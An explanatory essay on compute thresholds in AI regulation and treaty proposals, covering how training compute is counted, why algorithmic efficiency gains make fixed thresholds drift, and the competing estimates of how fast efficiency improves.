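# Adjusting Training-Compute Thresholds for Algorithmic Progress

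## What a compute threshold is and why a fixed one weakens

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, written into a law or treaty, above which training an AI model has legal consequences. Regulators use training compute because they can estimate it before a model exists, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. The European Union and several US states have adopted laws that use such thresholds, and proposals for international agreements on AI contain stricter ones. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. There is a growing literature in AI governance on how to adjust thresholds and what evidence to use.

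### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed over the whole training process. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One such chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

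Nobody tallies the steps one by one. For most language models a short formula is close enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains the six in the formula. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula counts only "active" parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token.

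Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the texts. Erben and colleagues include it and get 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Training typically achieves 20% to 60% of peak. At 40%, the cluster would need a little over two months to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Across 23 models for which both estimates were possible, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4. The European Commission accepts either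 method and allows a 30% margin of error in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025). An error of that size is tolerable when legislators choose thresholds a factor of ten apart.

Deciding what to include in the total is harder. EU law counts all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that another model writes). If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission expects the total to include the computation used to generate all 100. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns (distillation).

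Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large training run. They point out that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% more compute, and that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance ("scaling laws") describe pre-training alone. The first reason is now much weaker. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training, meaning everything after the first large run, took about 20% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025.

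### Caps and triggers

A threshold can be a cap, which forbids training above it, or a trigger, which leaves training above it lawful but attaches duties such as reporting, testing or licensing.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Crossing this threshold triggers obligations for the provider, which must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler describe this use of compute as an initial filter. Training compute is easy to calculate and available early, but it is a crude measure. Regulators should therefore use it to choose which models to examine more closely, and base the required safeguards on that examination.

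Caps appear in the treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, calling a cap a "strict" threshold and a trigger a "regulated" one. Four of the proposals, all from 2025, specify numbers: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

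| Law or proposal | Trigger (FLOP) | Cap (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | none | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | none | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | none | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10^25 | Proposal |
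| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | Proposal |

The caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below those of California and New York. The proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would have banned its training, and the other two would have required Meta to get a licence.

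Some of the proposals also limit computing speed, and therefore how soon anyone can reach the cap. Aguirre would forbid clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, and at that rate a run takes about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10^19 FLOP/s, at which the same run takes more than three years. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with the capacity of 16 H100s, which at full speed would need two years to reach their cap of 10^24 FLOP. They also cap post-training separately at 10^23 FLOP.

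The EU also has a lower trigger. The European Commission treats a model as "general-purpose", which carries lighter duties, if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The Commission derived that figure from eight existing models, most with one to four billion parameters. The duties attached to the main trigger of 10^25 FLOP have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the changes as a response to problems such as missing technical standards. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that it had not committed to doing so.

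In the United States, President Trump revoked the executive order when he took office, and the states have filled some of the gap. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

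New York's original RAISE Act used compute to decide which companies were "large" developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amended version instead uses annual revenue above $500 million, the same test as in California. Both laws now use compute to identify the models they cover and revenue to identify the companies with the heaviest duties. A small company that trains a very capable model cheaply would therefore escape those duties even if both states lowered their compute thresholds from 10^26.

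Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California may go further, though its proposed rules are not yet law. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom proposed mandatory safety standards, third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut AI systems down (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026).

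### Why the number goes stale

Two trends make capable models easier to build, but they affect a compute threshold differently. Algorithmic efficiency, the performance a training method yields per operation, rises as developers find better architectures, data and training procedures, so a given capability takes fewer operations. Hardware price-performance also rises, so a dollar buys more operations, but the capability still takes just as many.

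A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. At an illustrative price of $2 per hour, the run costs about $14 million. If the hourly price halves, the cost falls to $7 million and more companies can afford the run, but it still uses 10^25 operations, so the EU's threshold still applies and corresponds to the same capability. If instead the price stays at $2 and better methods cut the operations needed ninefold, the cost falls to about $1.6 million and the same capability takes only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold.

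Chips that run faster by handling numbers with fewer digits belong with the hardware trend, because the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Cheaper and denser hardware causes a different problem, because the same amount of compute fits into smaller buildings, where inspectors have a harder time finding it, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this problem, and it means inspectors must find smaller sites too.

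The ninefold cut is what two years of progress bring if compute needs fall threefold a year. That rate is an assumption for the sake of round numbers, though not an extravagant one: *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. If a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, then after *t* years it takes

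10^25 / 3^*t* FLOP

This gives 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 1.2 × 10^23 after four. The last figure is roughly the compute used to train the smallest model on the Commission's list, a language model with 600 million parameters.

EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer who stays just under the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 gets performance that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2023. The unchanged threshold then allows performance that took 27 times as much compute in 2023, which is above the level at which the US executive order would have required a report.

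This calculation assumes smooth, uniform progress, which is more accurate for average performance than for any particular skill. OpenAI's early versions of GPT-3, for instance, could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill can't assume that the compute needed for that skill will fall at the average rate.

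Some techniques improve a model while adding little to its measured training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Erben and colleagues examine one in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Applying it to a 405-billion-parameter model took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The model's average benchmark score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2 points, but such techniques can improve particular skills much more. A small model can also acquire abilities from a large one through distillation, and the Commission's guidelines don't count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total.

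The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that the drift may well be gradual, and that regulators can update the number and supplement it with other measures, such as effective compute and capability evaluations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a base year, so a run with better methods counts as a larger one. A capability evaluation tests what a trained model can do, from general benchmarks to specific dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler think both measures track risk more closely than raw FLOP but are much harder to carry out. An evaluation also requires a trained model, so regulators can't use it to decide whether that model's training run may begin.

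So far, the most advanced models have not fallen below the thresholds. Developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models rather than cheaper ones, and the compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Models fall below a fixed threshold later, when other developers reproduce last year's abilities with fewer operations. Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold is growing. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and Erben and colleagues mention aggressive projections of hundreds by the end of the year. They concluded that the EU should raise its threshold to 10^26, because the Commission has limited staff, who should spend their time on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A regulator who wanted to cover every model of a given ability would have to lower the threshold instead.

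## Deciding what the threshold should hold constant

Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. Four purposes come up in the literature, and they imply different adjustments.

A regulator may want to hold capability constant, so that the rules always cover models as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model was when legislators chose that threshold. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold has to fall. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models has to raise the threshold, because leading developers use more compute every year.

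If the aim is to hold risk constant, the threshold may move either way. Risk here means the harm a model is likely to do, which depends on its abilities but also on who wants to misuse them and how well everyone else can defend themselves. The remaining purpose is to keep the burden steady, whether that means the number of regulated companies or the workload of the agency that oversees them. This usually requires a rising threshold, since cheaper chips bring more developers over a fixed one every year. (An investment slump that shrank training runs would be an exception.)

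California legislators built the last purpose into SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes an amendment under which the bill would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the FLOP test would decide which models the bill covered. If the price halved, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The cost test would then raise the threshold to that amount, and would keep raising it automatically as compute got cheaper.

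### How far the purposes drift apart

Suppose two regulators start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. One wants the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, whose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range observed between 2018 and 2024. The other wants the threshold to keep matching the same level of capability while efficiency triples every year.

| Years since the start | Threshold that follows the frontier (FLOP) | Threshold that holds capability constant (FLOP) | Ratio |
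|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 14 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 180 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2,500 |

After three years, the threshold that follows the frontier has risen about 90-fold, and the one that holds capability constant has fallen 27-fold. Training methods are by then 27 times as efficient as at the start, so a model trained just below the higher threshold performs as well as one that would originally have taken 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, but its developer has no duties under that threshold. Under the lower threshold, the regulator oversees training runs that cost about half a million dollars each, at the same $2 per H100-hour.

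Both rates are assumptions. If frontier compute grew only twofold a year, the higher threshold would still rise eightfold in three years while the lower one fell. No single number can serve both purposes for long, but a law can contain two. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses attaching different duties to several thresholds, and the EU already has triggers at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Legislators could in principle reduce the lower trigger as efficiency improves and raise the upper one with the frontier.

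### What existing laws aim at

Policymakers have rarely chosen one purpose clearly. The revoked US executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, without stating what the updates should achieve. SB 1047 came closer to a goal of constant risk, because it would have required a state agency to keep the threshold on models that pose "a significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms".

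The EU AI Act is harder to interpret. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, because legislators who had a particular date in mind would have named it. On that interpretation, the threshold has to rise with the frontier. Yet the Act also directs the Commission to amend the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". If the aim is to keep covering the same capability, algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is not, because it changes only how many developers can afford a training run. Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters may have misunderstood this. They also criticise the Act's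 guidance for leaving out better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope with them, which they think should affect the threshold.

### Why risk can move either way

Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold has to fall. If methods become three times as efficient, a given ability takes a third of the compute, but the ability may also have become less dangerous. AI may help defenders of computer networks more than attackers. Malicious groups may shrink or lose interest for reasons unrelated to AI. Institutions may learn to handle attacks and failures that would once have overwhelmed them.

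The argument fits into a simple ratio, although Heim and Koessler do not write it this way. Let *g* be the yearly gain in efficiency. Let *a* be the yearly growth in the level of capability that society can safely absorb, measured by the compute that level would have taken with the original methods. A threshold that holds risk constant then changes each year by a factor of

*a* / *g*

If *g* is 3 and society does not adapt (*a* = 1), the threshold falls by a factor of three each year, which is Heim and Koessler's upper limit. If *a* is 2, it falls by a third each year, from 10^25 to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. If *a* is 3, it stays constant, and if *a* is 4, it rises to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP over the same period.

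The limit holds only while *a* is at least 1. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that malicious users may become more numerous or more skilled. In that case *a* could drop below 1, and the threshold would have to fall faster than efficiency improves. There is also no accepted way to measure *a*. Heim and Koessler call risk estimates for general-purpose AI highly immature, because there is little historical data and a vast number of scenarios to consider. A regulator trying to hold risk constant will therefore rely mostly on judgement.

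Heim and Koessler give the most weight to better knowledge. Regulators cover many models as a precaution. If evaluators then find that models of a certain size pose little risk, regulators can raise the threshold and concentrate on larger ones. Heim and Koessler therefore expect a precautionary threshold to rise over time. If evaluators instead found a serious danger at 10^25 FLOP, better knowledge would be a reason to stop raising the threshold.

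Efficiency gains are also a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller training runs now yield the same ability. But startups and university groups can afford those smaller runs, so a lower threshold places duties on many developers with few resources, and the agency has to oversee them all. In the example above, the regulated run cost about $14 million at the start and half a million three years later. Cheaper hardware adds to the burden without making any given model riskier. A regulator may raise the threshold to relieve that burden, but Heim and Koessler warn that society then accepts more risk. Even with better measurements of efficiency, legislators have to decide how much risk they will accept to spare small developers.

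### The case for following the frontier

Erben and colleagues, who want the EU to raise its threshold, also propose a general rule for later updates in a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) that does not represent the Commission's position. The threshold would cover the top N models by training compute in each review period, with N depending on the number of leading developers and how many models the agency can assess properly. Because frontier compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold that has to last six months must allow for about twofold growth.

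Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, partly because a lower threshold applies to old models as well as new ones. Suppose a model was trained with 10^24 FLOP at the start of the three-year example, when the threshold was 10^25 FLOP. The model has not improved since, but a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP now covers it, along with every other model of its generation trained with more compute than that. The agency would be assessing models that nobody thought worth assessing when they were new. As a possible remedy, they mention making coverage depend on when a model was developed, but they think this would complicate the law considerably.

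The complication seems manageable for models that developers don't update. A law could apply whatever threshold was in force when a training run began, and developers know their start dates. Old models that developers keep improving with new techniques are harder to deal with, because the regulator has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

Their other reasons are stronger. To lower the threshold at the right speed, a regulator has to know how fast efficiency is improving, but experiments to measure this at the scale of the leading models are prohibitively expensive. Breakthroughs also tend to come suddenly, so a threshold that fell at a steady rate would often be too high or too low. The EU has another way to regulate a dangerous small model, because the Commission can designate an individual model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. But that power is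 useful only after somebody has noticed the model, and the main advantage of a compute threshold is that it helps regulators notice models early.

The framework assumes that compute at the frontier grows faster than efficiency improves. Erben and colleagues believe that it does, though they stress how uncertain the measurements are. If efficiency gains overtook compute growth, the most capable models might no longer be the ones trained with the most compute, and the threshold might have to come down. But Erben and colleagues say that lowering it would fail if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones through post-training that uses little compute. A much lower threshold would then cover many models without singling out the advanced ones. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025.

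Erben and colleagues leave policymakers to choose between early warning of new abilities and coverage of every model that has them. Covering the top N models suits early warning. But the regulator stops covering a model once N larger ones exist, even if its abilities are still dangerous.

### The case for keeping a capability out of reach

Advocates of a halt to advanced AI development can't accept that outcome. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a treaty that caps training. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm, could substantially help someone develop a model that would, or could do either after modification. If developers become able to train such a model below the cap, states must lower the cap.

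Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that preventing the training of such a model is far easier than containing it afterwards. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few, so inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters. The largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, so no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A model that could automate AI research would be especially dangerous, because just running it could help produce better training methods.

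Setting a cap too high is therefore a more serious mistake than setting a trigger too high. An agency that misses some reports because its trigger is too high may be able to catch up later, but a single training run under a cap that is too high can produce the model that states wanted to prevent, and they may not be able to undo it. This explains much of the halt advocates' disagreement with Erben and colleagues, who are designing a trigger for an agency with limited staff. It also explains why societal adaptation has so little influence on the halt advocates' position, since they do not expect defences to make such a model tolerable.

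The drawback of this position is that the cap has to fall as fast as training efficiency improves. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the 60-fold rate, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would within three years have to fall to 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in under two days.

States can gain some time by setting a low initial cap. Scher and colleagues propose 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the compute used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 under an unchanged cap after one year. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

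The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also addresses the legacy problem. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many such models have public weights, so preventing their use is not feasible. The agreement would let people keep using these models, and its separate cap on post-training is meant to stop anyone from making an old model much stronger.

Even this proposal makes some allowance for burden. Scher and colleagues set their lower trigger at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, since a run of that size takes 16 H100s about a week. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year would reach that trigger in a little over four years. After that, enforcing the cap would also mean restricting some of the small projects the trigger was meant to exempt.

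Proposals for a cap agree more about updating it than about where it should start. *Taking control* (2023), an early plan for a moratorium, recommended a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which an international body would update. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect new methods to make any fixed threshold outdated soon, and they would use capability evaluations to recalibrate theirs. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would take more than six years to cover the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest proposed caps, so the starting level can matter more than several years of adjustment.

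### Whether to keep compute thresholds at all

Some critics think regulators should stop using compute to decide which models to regulate. The policy writer Dean Ball made this argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. If regulators raise the threshold as frontier models use more compute, he wrote, they cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If regulators leave it at 10^26 FLOP, much of the industry eventually comes under government oversight. Ball did not discuss lowering the threshold, but by his reasoning, doing so would burden the industry even sooner.

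Ball also thought that compute was the wrong kind of quantity to regulate. US law treats banks differently according to their size, but banks generally want to grow anyway. AI developers already want to cut their compute costs, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball would still have allowed reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels, so his objection was to basing heavier regulation on a compute threshold.

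Later that year, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answered critics of this kind. It argued that regulators need a cheap way to decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities. Otherwise they would have to require expensive evaluations of every new model, which many startups could not afford, and most of the thousands of evaluations would find nothing. Other filters, such as the number of users, are less closely related to performance, and regulators can measure some only after a model's release. The article favoured a threshold that rises slowly as each generation of models proves safe. This is a good defence of using thresholds to spot dangerous abilities when they first appear. But the article deliberately set aside what to do once those abilities spread to smaller models, which was half of Ball's complaint.

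Ball and Ramakrishnan's later paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposes regulating companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability, however often regulators update the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Reasoning models also improve when they get more computing time to answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. If AI systems begin to discover more efficient training methods themselves, the compute needed to reach a given ability could fall even faster.

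A spending test meets Transformer's demand for a filter that is easy to apply, because regulators can use it before a company trains anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. They also share Transformer's doubts about using dangerous capabilities as the initial trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

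But a spending test has the same weakness as a compute threshold that follows the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the biggest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. Strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan are most confident in recommending heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from misuse of AI, which would increase *a* in the ratio above and so reduce the need to lower a threshold.

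## Measuring how fast training becomes more efficient

A regulator who wants a threshold to keep covering the same capability has to know how fast training methods improve. Researchers express this as an efficiency index, which is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in a base year divided by the compute needed now. If a capability took 10^25 FLOP in the base year and takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP today, the index is 5, and the threshold should be a fifth of its original value.

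To estimate the index, researchers choose a measure of performance, collect models with known dates and training compute, and calculate how the compute needed for a given performance falls over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They rebuilt popular open-source models and compared them with AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute, or about 1.7 times less each year.

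Hernandez and Brown also noted that their method can't measure efficiency gains made before a capability first appears, because there is no earlier model to compare with. Older methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach that capability, so efficiency may improve faster before it first appears than afterwards. That would be a problem for a regulator mainly worried about a dangerous capability that no model has yet.

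### Where "threefold a year" comes from

The best-known estimate for language models is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered test results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had complete data for 231 of these models, released between 2012 and 2023: the publication date, the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and a score on one of three standard collections of text. The score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better.

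They started from a known scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for limited model size and limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the results of real models.

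The law has no date in it, so it can't describe progress. Ho and colleagues therefore replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with time:

N_eff = N × e^(*p*(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(*q*(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is the base year. If *p* is positive, a billion parameters in 2023 are as effective as more than a billion in 2012. Ho and colleagues fitted *p*, *q* and the other constants to the losses in their data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

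They tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In the version they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of *T* months corresponds to a yearly factor of

2^(12/*T*)

The central estimate is that training becomes 2.7 times as efficient each year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best versions of their statistical model, the interval for the halving time widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

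They also estimated how much of the progress came from the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. They added a term to the equation that lets transformers have a proportionally lower loss than other designs, and found that using a transformer was equivalent to having 7.2 times more compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Efficiency gains multiply, so the transformer's share of the progress is a ratio of logarithms. At the estimated rate, all the gains between 2014 and 2023 multiply to about 22,000, which makes the transformer's share log 7.2 / log 22,000, or about 20%. This is equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

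The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their data with a gain that large, and they warned that their results are not good evidence that developers can train a tiny model to match a huge one by applying every modern improvement.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, and their data end before reasoning models appeared. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) studied models from 2023 to 2025. Scher is also the lead author of the draft treaty that would cap training at 10^24 FLOP.

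Scher separates two things that people call algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Researchers can measure it fairly easily from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is the extra capability that the most capable models gain from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires estimating how well old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone used with them, so researchers usually have to extrapolate from smaller training runs.

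Catch-up may well be faster, because developers who follow a leader can use the leader's model to write training data for their own and already know the goal is achievable.

To measure catch-up progress, Scher took compute estimates from a database run by Epoch AI, a research group, and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in compute. For example, between December 2024 and September 2025, five models set successive records for the least compute used to score at least 30, and the compute needed fell 17-fold a year.

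The median across all the score levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold, the source of the "60×" in the title. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. If that pace held for a year, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold.

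The individual slopes are very noisy, though, ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used far less compute. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. One critic argued that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold.

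The same critic raised two objections that are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so newer models may look better than they are. Reasoning models also score higher partly because they use extra computing time on each answer. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catch-up progress, and forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year.

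Taking other evidence into account, Scher makes a best guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Barnett cites a range of 3- to 60-fold, but the top of that range is Scher's weighted average, which is three times Scher's best guess.

Catch-up progress is the right rate for a trigger meant to hold capability constant, because leading developers keep training above the trigger and everyone else learns from them. Under a cap, developers can also catch up at first by learning from stronger models that already exist. But if the cap works, nobody trains new models above it for them to learn from. Once they have matched the existing models, further gains have to come from original research, so the 2025 catch-up rate is likely to be too high.

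### Larger gains at larger scale

An index normally treats an improvement as reducing the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first removed improvements, such as the way word order is encoded, one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. For most of the improvements, the increase was less than a factor of two.

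The improvements also overlapped. Together, the tested changes made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before the transformer, but multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. A regulator who built an index by multiplying the gains from separate research papers could overstate progress in the same way.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from needing 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance to needing 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data,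 known as the Chinchilla rule, reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted reduced it by about 2.6. By their estimate, these changes together have made training 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain when measured logarithmically.

The total gain at 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20-fold over the eleven years to 2023. That is about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year at the larger scale.

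These results are hard to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer's advantage is 6.6-fold for a model of 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' figure at about the same scale is more than 50 times higher. Much of the difference comes from the assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that transformers have a fixed proportional advantage in loss and attributed the remaining progress to the passage of time, while Gundlach and colleagues let the advantage grow with compute.

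If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a rate measured at the frontier overstates progress below a cap. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16 at 10^27 FLOP, and that factor halves with every tenfold reduction in scale. At 10^24 FLOP, the method cuts compute only by a factor of 2. If a treaty body lowered a cap of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of 16 based on the frontier result, the new cap would be eight times too low. That error is on the safe side if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but it forbids many projects that are no more capable than before.

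The size of this effect is unknown at the scale of the proposed caps, which run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP and exceed even the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. They trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and their results are sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTMs. Nearly every developer has already switched to transformers, so the effect of future progress depends on whether the next improvements also favour large scale.

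*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a simple way to think about this. Let C be capability, T training compute and A the quality of the available methods. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

so that doubling A is as good as doubling T, at any scale. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

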